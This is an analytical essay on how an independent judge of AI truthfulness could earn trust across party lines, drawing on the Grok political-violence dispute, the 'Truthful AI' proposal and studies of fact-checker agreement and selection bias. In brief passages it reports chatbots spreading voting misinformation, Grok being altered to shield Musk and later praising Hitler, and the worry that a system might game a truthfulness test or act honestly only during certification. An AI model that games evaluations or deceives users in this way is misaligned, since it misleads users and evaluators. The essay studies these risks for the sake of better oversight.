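# What Makes an Independent Judge of AI Truthfulness Credible Across Party Lines

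## What would a judge of AI truthfulness judge, and why look to fact-checkers?

An independent judge of AI truthfulness is a body that tests what AI systems state, publishes verdicts on whether it is true, and is separate from the companies that build the systems. *Arbiter* here means any body that does this kind of work, whether it judges AI systems or politicians. Demand for an independent judge of AI has grown with the use of chatbots. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey that McQue (2026) cites in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, some chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates.

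Professional fact-checkers have judged the claims of human speakers, mostly politicians, for more than twenty years, even though political parties dislike being corrected. Their record is the closest precedent for an arbiter of AI truthfulness. Most of the evidence about their work comes from the United States, and it may not apply well to countries with more parties or a different press.

### A disputed answer

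In June 2025 a user on the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Gizmodo's *Elon Says He's Working to 'Fix' Grok After AI Disagrees With Him* (2025) reproduces Grok's reply that right-wing violence had been "more frequent and deadly", with the caveats that left-wing violence was rising, reporting might be biased, and definitions of violence varied. Musk called the answer "objectively false", accused Grok of parroting legacy media, and added, "Working on it." When another user asked Grok whether it agreed with Musk, it gave figures of 267 right-wing incidents with 91 deaths and 66 left-wing incidents with 19 deaths.

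Public radio reporters sided with the chatbot, writing in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that its statement had been true since at least 2001. The Independent noted that conservatives had already complained that Grok favoured liberals. Like Grok, the federal AI search tool that President Trump unveiled in September 2026 contradicted its powerful backer. Its answers conflicted with his claims about election fraud and immigration, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump's Government Chatbot Contradicts His Claims* (2026).

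Both sides made the statistic behind the quarrel sound simpler than it is. In *Politically Motivated Killers*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 363 murders by right-wing attackers and 68 by left-wing attackers in the United States from 1975 to 2025, a ratio of more than five to one. But the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing alone killed 168 people, and without it the ratio drops below three to one. Islamist attackers, whom the question to Grok left out, account for 87 percent of all the deaths, nearly all of them on September 11, 2001.

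Much also depends on the counting rules. Cato counts only attacks that killed someone and excludes hate crimes with no wider political aim. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another think tank, counts plots as well as attacks, but only where life was at risk. Daniel Byman, who co-wrote its 2025 analysis, explained in The Public's Radio's *A report claims left-wing terrorism is rising* that this rule excludes a swastika on a synagogue and the arson attacks on Tesla. The same attack can also be classified differently. When a gunman killed four people at a Mormon meetinghouse in Michigan in 2025, Just Security's *Correctly Assessing Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* described the attack as possible right-wing violence. Cato classified it as "other" because the killer's motive was hatred of Mormons.

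### Truthfulness, honesty and slant

*Truthfulness* is the extent to which a system's statements are true, whatever the system may "believe". By this measure, Grok's main claim holds up well, but its sourcing looks weaker. Grok attributed its figures to CSIS and to a study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. If that was the 2022 study usually cited in this debate, it could cover only the start of the period, because its data end in 2018. Anyone with the reply and the studies can check both the claim and the sourcing.

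*Honesty* is the degree to which a system's statements match what it internally represents as true. The exchange on X provides no evidence about this. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, doubt that outsiders can evaluate the honesty of an arbitrary AI system, because a developer who wanted to leave room for lying could build a system too opaque to interpret. They also point to a loophole. If xAI had retrained Grok until it represented the opposite claim as true, its new answer would be honest but false.

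*Political slant* is a systematic tilt toward one side in the choice of facts, arguments or wording, and it can exist without any false statement. Grok's first reply named the Capitol riot and the El Paso shooting as right-wing examples but only the 2020 protests as a left-wing one. That might be slant or a fair sample of the deadliest events, and one answer isn't enough to tell which. Comparing many answers to matched questions can settle this up to a point. *Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026) reports that a 2026 Washington Post test of roughly this kind rated ChatGPT left-leaning 80 percent of the time. Any such score depends on where the tester puts the political middle.

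An outsider who sees only a model's outputs can check the truthfulness of each statement and estimate slant across many statements. Outputs give only indirect evidence about honesty, such as a system contradicting itself under follow-up questions, so an arbiter without access to the model's internals should not claim to judge its honesty.

### Deserving trust and having it

An arbiter's *warranted credibility* is how much it deserves trust because its verdicts are accurate and its procedure is fair. Its *perceived legitimacy* is how much people accept its right to decide, including when they dislike the verdict.

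Either can exist without the other. Evans and colleagues give the example of Fox News, which lost trust among Trump supporters for correctly calling the 2020 election for Joe Biden. Cato had a similar experience in 2025. An earlier version of its count put right-wing killings at 391 and left-wing killings at 65. Baptist News Global's *Conservatives condemn report citing conservative political violence* recounts how conservative outlets and groups attacked the count as skewed or fake. The critics had some grounds, since Cato later conceded that online commentators had found errors. It stopped including doubtful cases and had four people code each attacker's ideology independently; they agreed 95.7 percent of the time. The totals moved to 363 and 68, which changed the picture very little. Much of what we can learn from the fact-checkers' record is whether better procedures like these win over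 people who dislike the result.

An arbiter needs to be both accurate and widely trusted. If it is accurate but half the country distrusts it, that half ignores its verdicts, and a company gains little by doing well on its tests. An arbiter that is trusted but inaccurate is probably worse, because people who trust it stop checking for themselves, so its mistakes spread further than they would have with no arbiter.

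### The 2021 proposal and the "Ministry of Truth"

Evans and colleagues made the fullest early proposal for arbiters of AI, a year before ChatGPT came out. They wanted a standard that third parties could verify, so they chose avoiding *negligent falsehoods* rather than honesty. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, and that a contemporary AI system could feasibly have recognised as such.

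Evaluators first estimate how likely a statement is to be true, using everything now known. They then ask whether an AI system at the time should have known better, by comparing the statement with what similar systems would say or by running their own benchmark systems. In one version, the evaluators and the benchmark each give the statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and it counts as a negligent falsehood only if both scores fall below a threshold. A plain average of such scores would let many half-truths outweigh a flagrant lie, so the paper suggests weighting each statement by (1 − accuracy)^*a*. Four statements of accuracy 0.75 weigh as much as one complete falsehood when *a* = 1, but it takes 256 of them when *a* = 4.

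For questions that evaluators cannot settle, such as the effect of minimum wages on unemployment, the proposal penalises overconfidence and allows hedged statements. Grok's reply, which conceded that "precise attribution remains contentious", would probably have passed. Musk's "objectively false" would have been less likely to pass if an AI had written it.

Evans and colleagues imagined several kinds of institution that could judge AI truthfulness. *Certifiers* would test a system before release, and would need a guarantee that the public gets the same system they tested. *Adjudicators* would rule on statements that users challenge afterwards, and would need a record of the conversation. Other organisations might test released systems for falsehoods and publish what they find, as consumer-protection bodies do with products.

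Evans and colleagues warn that a central institution that decides what counts as true speech recalls the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The risk is *capture*, in which a funder, a government, a party or the body being judged controls the arbiter's verdicts. A faction might appoint sympathetic judges, whose early rulings then become precedent. To guard against this, Evans and colleagues suggest letting AI systems voice almost any opinion with suitable caveats, tying verdicts to evidence instead of past rulings, and having several arbiters or decentralised ones like Wikipedia. They admit that having more arbiters also creates more chances for one of them to be captured.

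Readers who debated the paper online thought this too hopeful. One argued that people, if left alone, will learn that chatbots talk a lot of nonsense and discount what they say. Prestigious "Ministries of Truth" would instead train and certify chatbots to repeat the party line, and the seal would make the public more likely to believe it. Another reader doubted that caveats help, since partisans disagree about which questions are controversial, and saw fact-checkers as a discouraging precedent because they choose the statement, the experts and how literally to read the words.

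The paper's side replied that capture comes in degrees, that an arbiter's error rate should be measured and compared with the alternatives, and that most questions people ask AI have nothing to do with politics. This seems right for nonpolitical questions, such as chemistry homework. For political questions, it mostly restates the problem, because somebody has to measure the error rate and both parties have to accept the measurement.

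### How fact-checking became an institution

Time and The New Yorker set up departments in the 1920s to check their own articles, as Graves and Amazeen (2019) recount in *Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism*. In its newer sense, fact-checking means publicly judging the truth of something somebody else has already said. American forerunners of this newer kind include the "adwatch" stories of the 1990s, in which reporters scrutinised campaign commercials, and amateur websites such as Snopes, which began debunking rumours in 1995.

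Three journalist-led outlets made fact-checking a recognised form of reporting: FactCheck.org in 2003, then PolitiFact and The Washington Post's Fact Checker in 2007. Their founders were reacting against journalists' habit of quoting both sides without judging which was right. Michael Dobbs, who started the Post's column, wanted reporters to "sift the evidence and reach conclusions". Brooks Jackson of FactCheck.org thought journalism should become more of an "umpire/referee". *Border Patrol* (Singer, 2021) quotes both men.

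Fact-checking spread quickly. Graves and Amazeen report 149 active outlets in 53 countries in early 2018, more than a third of them outside any news organisation. By 2020, Singer cited nearly 240. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), an umbrella body at the nonprofit Poynter Institute, dates from 2015. Its code of principles commits members to being open about their sources, funding and methods.

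### One fact-check, step by step

FactCheck.org's *What We Know About Political Violence in America* (2025) covers the same dispute as Grok's answer and follows the usual procedure closely enough to serve as an example.

1. **Choosing a claim.** After the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, President Trump said: "The violence comes largely from the left." Fact-checkers look for discrete factual statements and leave opinions alone. This one concerns a quantity, and the administration was using it to justify action against liberal groups.
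2. **Fixing what it means.** The article sets the remark beside similar ones from Trump's circle, including his son's stronger version, that the violence "only goes one way".
3. **Gathering evidence.** Checkers rely on independent authorities, which in practice are mostly official or academic. Here they included federal threat assessments, the CSIS and Cato counts, and a researcher at Princeton. FactCheck.org also asked the Justice Department why it had taken a report on far-right attacks off its website, and got no comment.
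4. **Weighing it.** The article warns that researchers count different things, so that their findings are hard to compare.
5. **Giving a verdict.** Trump and his administration had "wrongly framed" political violence as one-sided. FactCheck.org left it at that, in words. PolitiFact would have placed the claim on its Truth-O-Meter, a *verdict scale* of six steps from "true" to "pants on fire". Most outlets use some scale; others think scales crude.
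6. **Publishing the working.** A reader should be able to retrace the route from evidence to verdict. Singer describes this "showing your work" as central to fact-checkers' claim to objectivity.

Fact-checkers use judgment at almost every step. CSIS found five left-wing attacks and plots and one right-wing attack between January and early July 2025, so a checker who counted incidents in that period would have found Trump right. But the right-wing attack killed two people and the left-wing incidents killed nobody, so a checker who counted deaths would have found him wrong, as would one who went back to 2020. Academic critics have such choices in mind when, as Graves and Amazeen report, they accuse fact-checkers of a "naive epistemology" that treats matters of interpretation as plain fact.

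### Where the comparison holds, and where it breaks

Like a fact-checker, an arbiter of AI must pick statements, decide what they mean, trust some authorities over others, and present its verdict to people who may not want it. Some fact-checkers have already started checking chatbots. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online, and several models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its own checks.

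The biggest advantage an arbiter of AI has over a political fact-checker is that it can ask a model whatever it chooses. A fact-checker can only select from what politicians decide to say, and every selection invites a charge of bias. The arbiter can fix its list of questions before seeing any answers, ask the same question thousands of times, and swap the parties' names to see what changes. It needs many answers to catch rare falsehoods. If a system states a falsehood once in a thousand answers, a test of 1,000 answers has a 37 percent chance of catching none, and it takes about 3,000 to bring that down to 5 percent.

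Other differences make the job harder. A politician's remarks are public, but a chatbot answers in private and tailors its answers to the user, so opponents never hear most of them. In a field experiment that Graves and Amazeen describe, American state legislators who were reminded of the reputational risk from fact-checkers later made fewer claims that fact-checkers scrutinized. A model has no reputation to protect, so this pressure has to fall on the company behind it. The judge may also know less than the AI. In 2021 Evans and colleagues could assume that a group of human experts would outperform AI on almost any question, but that assumption is no longer safe.

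A model can also change so quickly that a verdict from one month is of little use the next. PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X* reports that in February 2025 users discovered someone had altered Grok so that it would not name Musk as a spreader of misinformation. On July 4, after weeks of promising an overhaul, Musk announced an improved version. Within days it was praising Hitler, and xAI took it offline for a time.

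Finally, a developer who knows the test can tune a model to it. Evans and colleagues note that if an arbiter divides falsehoods by total claims, a system can improve its score by padding its answers with obvious truths. They also worry about a system that is truthful during certification but lies to real users. A fixed list of questions protects the arbiter against charges of bias, most convincingly when the list is public, but a public list is also the easiest kind to train for.

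## Do fact-checkers reach the same verdicts?

Fact-checking requires judgment at almost every step, so two careful outlets could reach different verdicts on the same claim. If that happened often, a verdict would depend as much on who wrote it as on the claim. Several studies have compared the leading American fact-checkers, with main results ranging from almost complete agreement to "little agreement". Much of that range comes from differences in the studies' methods, starting with whether they corrected for agreement by chance.

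### Agreement by chance

Suppose two checkers each rate the same 100 claims as true or false, with these results:

| | Checker B says false | Checker B says true |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker A says false** | 85 | 5 |
| **Checker A says true** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 claims out of 100. But each of them calls 90 percent of claims false, so they would agree often even if they handed out verdicts at random in those proportions. Both would say "false" 81 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would say "true" 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), which makes 82 percent agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts this chance agreement and asks how much of the remaining room the checkers filled:

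κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The 0.44 is low because Checker B agrees with only half of Checker A's "true" verdicts, compared with 94 percent of the "false" ones. If the same pair had agreed on 45 false claims and 45 true ones and disagreed on the other 10, raw agreement would still be 90 percent, but kappa would be 0.80.

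Real fact-checks are nearly as lopsided as the example. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) sorts the verdicts on 214,646 claims from around the world into 76.3 percent false, 19.4 percent unclear and 4.3 percent true. Two checkers drawing verdicts at random in those proportions would agree 62 percent of the time, so 70 percent raw agreement on such a sample would give a kappa of only about 0.2.

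Kappa can also understate how much fact-checkers agree. In its basic form, it counts a disagreement between "half true" and "mostly false" as heavily as one between "true" and "pants on fire".

### Merging two verdict scales

The highest agreement figures come from campaign advertising. Michelle Amazeen, a mass communication scholar, compared the conclusions of FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and The Washington Post's Fact Checker about television ads in the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns, and found them highly consistent. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 53 claims from 2008 and 97 from 2012. Every combination of outlets agreed at least 95 percent of the time. In 2012, FactCheck.org and the Post agreed on 48 of 49 claims, or 98 percent.

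Amazeen treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same verdict, so "mostly false" from one outlet and "pants on fire" from another would count as agreement. She told Poynter (2017) that she had found little correspondence between the outlets' scales. The Post awards one to four Pinocchios, and one Pinocchio does not consistently correspond to PolitiFact's "mostly true". FactCheck.org has no scale. Merging the ratings was therefore reasonable, but it means her result shows only that the outlets agreed an ad was inaccurate. They may have differed a good deal over how inaccurate it was.

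Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, treated each rating on the scales as a separate category. Among 1,178 fact-checks by PolitiFact and 325 by the Post, all of statements by 2016 presidential candidates, she found 77 statements that both outlets had checked. They gave the same rating to 49 of these, or 64 percent, and similar ratings to another 22. The 2017 abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?*, gave a harsher assessment. It reports "little agreement" and a kappa of 0.52, which it calls much lower than social scientists accept when two people code the same material. The published abstract omits the kappa and says the fact-checkers did fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but agreed much less on ratings such as "half true" and "mostly false".

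In the 2017 version, Lim also wrote that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings", and mocking headlines followed. Poynter, which houses the fact-checkers' umbrella body and so had a stake in the result, checked Lim's tables and found no completely opposite ratings. On a five-step scale, no statement had a 1 from one outlet and a 4 or 5 from the other. Lim had counted ratings as opposite after splitting each outlet's scale into a true half and a false half, with PolitiFact's "half true" and the Post's two Pinocchios just on the true side. PolitiFact rated four of the 14 statements "mostly false" while the Post gave them two Pinocchios. PolitiFact rated three more "half true" while the Post gave them three Pinocchios.

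PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, objected that two Pinocchios could mean either "half true" or "mostly false". If she is right, some of these cases were not disagreements. Amazeen and Lim both reduced the scales to two verdicts, but Amazeen put the dividing line next to "true", where few ratings fall, while Lim put it in the middle, where many do.

### A database of falsehoods

The Post tried to log every false or misleading statement Donald Trump made during his first term as president, and its database reached 30,573 entries. In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) searched it for the 513 Trump statements that PolitiFact had rated from "half true" to "pants on fire". Two entries matched if they shared a topic and, where possible, a short phrase, and their dates were no more than three days apart. They found 77.4 percent of the statements.

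The researchers could compare the severity of the ratings for 109 statements. The correlation was 0.451, which means that one outlet's rating accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other's. Agreement was nearly perfect for "pants on fire" statements, but the number of Pinocchios given to "half true" statements seemed random. Most of the differences were a single step, and only six were two steps. For example, the Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact called it half true because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State.

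Markowitz and colleagues conclude that fact-checkers are "remarkably consistent" once they agree on what to check, but their main comparison can't support this. The Post's database held only statements that the Post considered false or misleading, and the copy it gave the researchers left out those with the mildest rating, one Pinocchio. Any statement in it that PolitiFact had also judged false would therefore look like agreement. If the Post had checked a statement and found it true, the statement would be missing, and the researchers would have counted it as one the Post had not selected. About 35 percent of PolitiFact's "half true" statements were missing, compared with about 20 percent of those with harsher ratings. Some of the missing statements may be disagreements, though the Post may also have given them one Pinocchio or never checked them.

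To address this, the researchers searched the database for 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "true" or "mostly true". They found only one, which is evidence of agreement, although a search for exact wording would miss paraphrases. They also looked up 100 randomly chosen PolitiFact checks of Trump's statements on two other sites. Snopes had covered eight of the statements and FactCheck.org 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about whether any of them was true. But only three of those 29 matches were for statements PolitiFact had rated "true" or "mostly true", so we learn very little about how often checkers agree on accurate claims.

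The study also provides little evidence about party bias. For Joe Biden's first 100 days as president, it included only 11 PolitiFact statements, six of which the Post had also checked.

### Deciding which claims are the same

Before comparing two verdicts, a researcher has to decide whether they concern the same claim. Marietta, Barker and Bowser, in *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (2015), used the loosest rule and matched fact-checks by subject. They analysed what PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Post had published about whether climate change is real, how much influence racism has and what harm the national debt does. The outlets agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had addressed racism. Marietta and colleagues conclude that fact-checking is of limited use to citizens trying to decide between rival versions of reality.

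Fact-checkers can reach different verdicts about the debt without contradicting each other, because they may be checking different statements. One politician may have exaggerated the debt's size, while another may have correctly described the interest payments. The different verdicts are still a fair worry for a reader who wants to know what to think about the debt.

In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used software to compare the claims in 11,639 Snopes fact-checks with those in 10,710 from PolitiFact, all published between January 2016 and August 2022. The software scored the similarity of two claims by the words they shared, with more weight on rare words, and treated a score of at least 0.5 out of 1 as a match. It found a PolitiFact match for 749 of Snopes's claims. The two outlets rated 521 of these identically (69.6 percent) and 228 differently.

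Merging "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false" removed only 35 of the 228 differences. The researchers then read all 228 pairs and sorted them by the reason for the difference:

| Reason | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more kinds of rating | 98 | Snopes uses labels such as "miscaptioned", "scam" and "satire", which PolitiFact's scale lacks |
| Different focus | 59 | That Congress gave itself a 21 percent pay rise: "false" at Snopes, "mostly false" at PolitiFact |
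| Not actually the same claim | 57 | That five people died in the Capitol riot ("true" at Snopes); that only one person died that day ("false" at PolitiFact) |
| Different timing | 13 | That the rapper DMX had a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack: "unproven" at Snopes, "false" at PolitiFact three days later |
| Contradiction | 1 | That Ben Carson wanted illegal immigrants caught voting to lose their citizenship: "mostly true" at Snopes, "mostly false" at PolitiFact |

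Lee and colleagues count only the last row as conflict and report one conflicting verdict in 749. This understates the disagreement, though some of the exclusions are justified. Most of the 98 differences of scale are not real disagreements. For example, a photo that Snopes calls "miscaptioned" and PolitiFact calls "false" has received the same verdict in substance. The 13 differences of timing are not real disagreements either if the evidence changed between the two checks.

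The 59 differences of focus are harder to dismiss. In the pay-rise case, both outlets knew that congressional salaries had not changed since 2009, but they disagreed about how much truth was left in the claim. PolitiFact was more lenient because a 2022 spending bill had raised the budgets of lawmakers' offices. The one official contradiction began similarly. Carson had written that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact thought it could cover any American. The two cases differ mainly in how far apart the ratings were.

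The software probably also mismatched some of the 521 pairs with identical ratings, which the researchers did not re-read. Lee and colleagues' *Matching claims appendix* (2023) describes a test of the software on claims that Lim's raters had already matched by hand. A quarter of the software's matches were wrong, and it missed nearly a third of the real ones. The 57 mismatches are also a quarter of the 228 pairs that the researchers read. If the same error rate holds for the pairs with identical ratings, about 130 of those are mismatches too. Two different claims can easily share a "false" rating when most of the claims that outlets check are false. Because the review could remove only spurious disagreements, it could only raise the agreement rate.

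A more even-handed count would exclude the mismatches and the differences of timing, treat the differences of scale as agreement, and treat the other 60 as disagreements. By that count, the ratings agree on 619 of 679 pairs, or 91 percent. Also excluding the estimated 130 mismatches among the identical ratings lowers the figure to 89 percent. So Snopes and PolitiFact seem to agree on about nine in ten of the claims they both check.

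### Newer comparisons

*FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) presents the dataset best suited to a larger study. It holds 118,112 claims from 39 organisations that publish in English and have signed up to a professional code, including 2,977 claims that more than one organisation checked. Altuncu and colleagues do not calculate how often the verdicts agree. Any such calculation will have to allow for errors in the data, because a language model assigned the standardised rating for about four in ten of the fact-checks, and it got 85 percent of ratings right in testing.

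A study by Lelo (2023) of Brazil's 2022 presidential election found 142 overlapping fact-checks among five Brazilian outlets, with matching verdicts in 97 of them (68 percent). This rate is close to Lim's 64 percent and to the 70 percent that Lee and colleagues found before adjustment. It suggests that the American results are not peculiar to American outlets, though one election is limited evidence.

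These studies all compare published articles, and outlets choose what to publish. Giving several checkers the same material is a cleaner test. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that Renault and colleagues did this in 2026, hiring three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts of the kind that people on X ask chatbots to verify. The three agreed only 59.3 percent of the time. The low figure may be partly due to the posts, since people tend to ask about things they find hard to judge, while a fact-checking outlet can skip claims it cannot settle. An arbiter of AI would face the same difficulty if it tested chatbots on the questions people actually ask.

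### Agreement without accuracy

Two fact-checkers can agree and both be wrong, so their disagreements show only the minimum number of errors. When they disagree on a true-or-false question, exactly one is mistaken. In the worked example, the 10 disagreements therefore mean at least 10 errors among the 200 verdicts, an average error rate of at least 5 percent. If the checkers were also wrong about every claim on which they agreed, their average error rate would be 95 percent, with the same raw agreement and kappa.

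Scholars debated this point in the journal *Critical Review*. Uscinski and Butler contended in 2013 that fact-checkers' methods for choosing statements, weighing evidence and reaching verdicts were not scientifically rigorous. Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that Uscinski and Butler had taken some of their examples from outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently. She also took the agreement among fact-checkers as a sign of their accuracy. Uscinski answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* (2015) that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as easily as shared access to the truth.

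Uscinski is right that agreement among fact-checkers doesn't prove accuracy, but that doesn't show that they are biased. They could agree for reasons other than being right. They rely on many of the same official and academic sources, many have similar training and may have a similar outlook, and they read each other's work. For example, PolitiFact cited Snopes's earlier check when it rated the DMX claim false. The American Press Institute praises fact-checkers for linking to one another's reporting. The links do help readers, but a second verdict is weaker confirmation of the first when it draws on it.

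Shared errors are easiest to see when researchers plant the mistake. In *JuryProbe* (2026), three AI judges all accepted the false statement that the baseball player Alex Rodriguez had been suspended for 169 games. All three rejected it when given a reference text with the correct number, 211. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) measures how much judges' errors overlap by applying the kappa formula to them. The result is 0 if two judges' errors coincide as often as their accuracy alone would predict, and 1 if they make their errors on the same claims. This calculation requires a list of correct answers, and for disputed political claims there is no list that both sides accept.

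Without one, the most persuasive evidence would be agreement between checkers with opposing biases, such as a conservative outlet and a liberal one. None of the American studies described here set out to compare such checkers. The FACTors dataset might allow it. Altuncu and colleagues ran the text of its fact-checks through a model that predicts political slant, and more organisations scored left of centre than right, though a significant number scored on the right. They caution that the model's accuracy limits these scores, so a study would need a better way to establish each organisation's political leaning.

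Markowitz and three colleagues researched 10 Trump statements themselves, without consulting any published fact-checks. They were unanimous on eight. On each of the other two, one researcher thought the statement was false but found the evidence too ambiguous to say so. Avoiding published fact-checks guarded against copying, but the result doesn't answer Uscinski's objection, since four academics may share the journalists' outlook.

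### Plain falsehoods and the middle of the scale

Professional fact-checkers nearly always agree about plain falsehoods but often disagree about statements in the middle of the scale. This finding holds up best across these studies. Lim found it in campaign statements, and Markowitz and colleagues found it in presidential ones. The studies provide less evidence about plainly true statements because their samples contain so few.

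The wording of the ratings makes disagreement likely. Markowitz and colleagues summarise PolitiFact's scale as follows: a "half true" statement is partly accurate but has key omissions, and a "mostly false" one has a little truth but leaves out critical facts. Two honest people can agree on what a politician left out and still disagree about whether it was key or critical. Lim adds that politicians sometimes deliberately use ambiguous language.

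People can disagree even when they only have to classify someone else's verdict. Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 of Grok's replies by whether the chatbot had called a post true, called it false, given a mixed answer or declined to judge. The two coders agreed on 84 percent of the replies, with a kappa of 0.76. Among the 72 replies that both coded as either true or false, they agreed on 99 percent. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether an answer counted as mixed.

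Fact-checkers have tried different ways to manage the problem. FactCheck.org doesn't use ratings and calls a statement "misleading" when it is accurate but out of context. Its founder, Brooks Jackson, told the American Press Institute he was relieved to avoid "Pinocchio bargaining" with the people he checks. PolitiFact kept its scale but tightened its procedure before the 2012 election. Its journalists now ask whether a claim is literally true, whether there is another way to read it, whether the speaker has proved it, and how PolitiFact handled similar claims before. The last question should make PolitiFact's ratings more consistent with each other, but it doesn't bring them closer to the Post's.

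Fact-checkers can still disagree when they have only two verdicts to choose from. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with fact-checking experience to judge claims from chatbots' answers about the news as either "true" or "false". The instructions were to answer "false" only if the evidence clearly contradicted a claim, and "true" if the claim was ambiguous or legitimately disputed. This rule prevents disagreement over middle ratings, but raters still have to decide how clear a contradiction must be. Readers also can't tell from a "true" verdict whether the evidence supports a claim or merely fails to refute it. Better instructions can increase agreement, at least on a simpler task. When experts in the same project classified the type of source that a chatbot had cited, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa)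 rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after Wilde and colleagues refined the guidelines.

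## Does the choice of what to check make a referee partisan?

Two fact-checkers can agree on every verdict and still give a lopsided picture of politics if both look for one party's worst claims. Bias in *selection*, the choice of which statements to check, is hard to prove because readers see only the statements that a checker picked. The Federalist, in *How PolitiFact Slants Its Truth Ratings Against Republicans* (2016), accused PolitiFact of this bias but conceded that it is "extremely hard to pin down" which facts PolitiFact declines to check.

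### How fact-checkers pick claims

In *RJI Student Innovation Fellow finds fact checking trickier than anticipated*, Haas describes a semester at PolitiFact around the 2018 midterm elections and interviews with the heads of the three main American fact-checking outlets. The outlets look for claims that evidence can prove or disprove, which rules out opinions and predictions. They favour prominent speakers, above all the president, and subjects in the news. They give low priority to claims that an average person would recognise as false. Readers suggest about 30 percent of the claims PolitiFact checks and about half of those in The Washington Post's Fact Checker.

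Fact-checkers give doubt about a claim as much weight as its news value. Under PolitiFact's guidelines, quoted in Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*, staff consider whether a typical person would hear the statement and wonder whether it is true. Bill Adair, PolitiFact's founder, said in 2009, "We choose to check things we are curious about", and added that his staff would check a statement if they thought the speaker was wrong. FactCheck.org often drops a claim that turns out to be true. "We're not going to give politicians bonus points for being accurate," its director, Eugene Kiely, told Haas.

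These rules make sense for a news outlet, since few readers want an article confirming that a senator got the unemployment rate right. But they leave a lot to the editor's judgment. Kiely called it "eerie" how often the three outlets check the same statement, yet Lim found only 77 statements that both the Post and PolitiFact had checked. Kiely also thought that in 2010 FactCheck.org had probably written more about Democratic ads than Republican ones, because Democrats fighting to keep the House were making over-the-top claims. PolitiFact gave most of its harshest ratings that year to Republicans.

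### What a party tally can't show

The PolitiFact figures come from a 2011 Smart Politics article by Eric Ostermeier, a political scientist at the University of Minnesota. Between January 2010 and January 2011, PolitiFact rated 191 statements by current and former Republican officeholders and 179 by Democratic ones. It rated 39 percent of the Republican statements "false" or "pants on fire", compared with 12 percent of the Democratic statements. Ostermeier suspected selection bias. Another political scientist, John Sides, had found a similar ratio in 2009 in a few dozen verdicts on health care claims. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Sides concluded that opponents of the reform had been more dishonest.

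Neither conclusion follows from the ratings. Suppose parties A and B each make 1,000 claims, and 10 percent of A's and 20 percent of B's are false. A checker who looks for doubtful claims picks half of the false claims and 5 percent of the true ones from each party. The table shows the result and another way to reach the same tally for B.

| | False claims made | True claims made | False claims checked | True claims checked |
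|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Party A** | 100 | 900 | 50 (half) | 45 (5%) |
| **Party B, if 20% of its claims are false** | 200 | 800 | 100 (half) | 40 (5%) |
| **Party B, if 10% of its claims are false** | 100 | 900 | 100 (all) | 40 (about 4.4%) |

In the second row, the checker treats the parties alike and B makes twice as many false claims as A. In the third, B is exactly as truthful as A, but the checker catches all of B's false claims and only half of A's. B's published record is 100 false and 40 true in both cases, so nobody can tell from the tally which case is real. The percentages mislead even when the checker is fair, because 53 percent of A's checked claims and 71 percent of B's are false, far above the real rates of 10 and 20 percent.

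A short formula shows why:

false checked / true checked = (false made / true made) × (share of false claims picked / share of true claims picked)

The last term is the checker's selectivity, which is 10 for a checker who picks half of the false claims and 5 percent of the true ones. B's result of 2.5 could come from 1/4 × 10 or from 1/9 × 22.5. Readers can observe the 2.5 but neither of the numbers multiplied to get it.

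The same formula shows how much bias would explain Ostermeier's figures. PolitiFact rated 74 Republican claims false and 117 better, and 22 Democratic claims false and 157 better. If the ratings were fair and the two parties equally truthful, PolitiFact's preference for false claims would have to be about 4.5 times as strong when it picked from Republicans. That is a large bias, though a newsroom could produce it by choosing Republican claims that sounded wrong and Democratic claims that sounded interesting. A smaller bias combined with a real difference in truthfulness between the parties would explain the figures equally well.

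Ostermeier also counted 85 statements by activists, commentators and groups outside elected office. PolitiFact rated 29 percent of the conservatives' statements and 31 percent of the liberals' as false or worse. A newsroom generally hostile to conservatives would presumably have rated these conservatives harshly too, but only 29 of the statements came from liberals, so the comparison is weak.

### The academic critique and the party complaints

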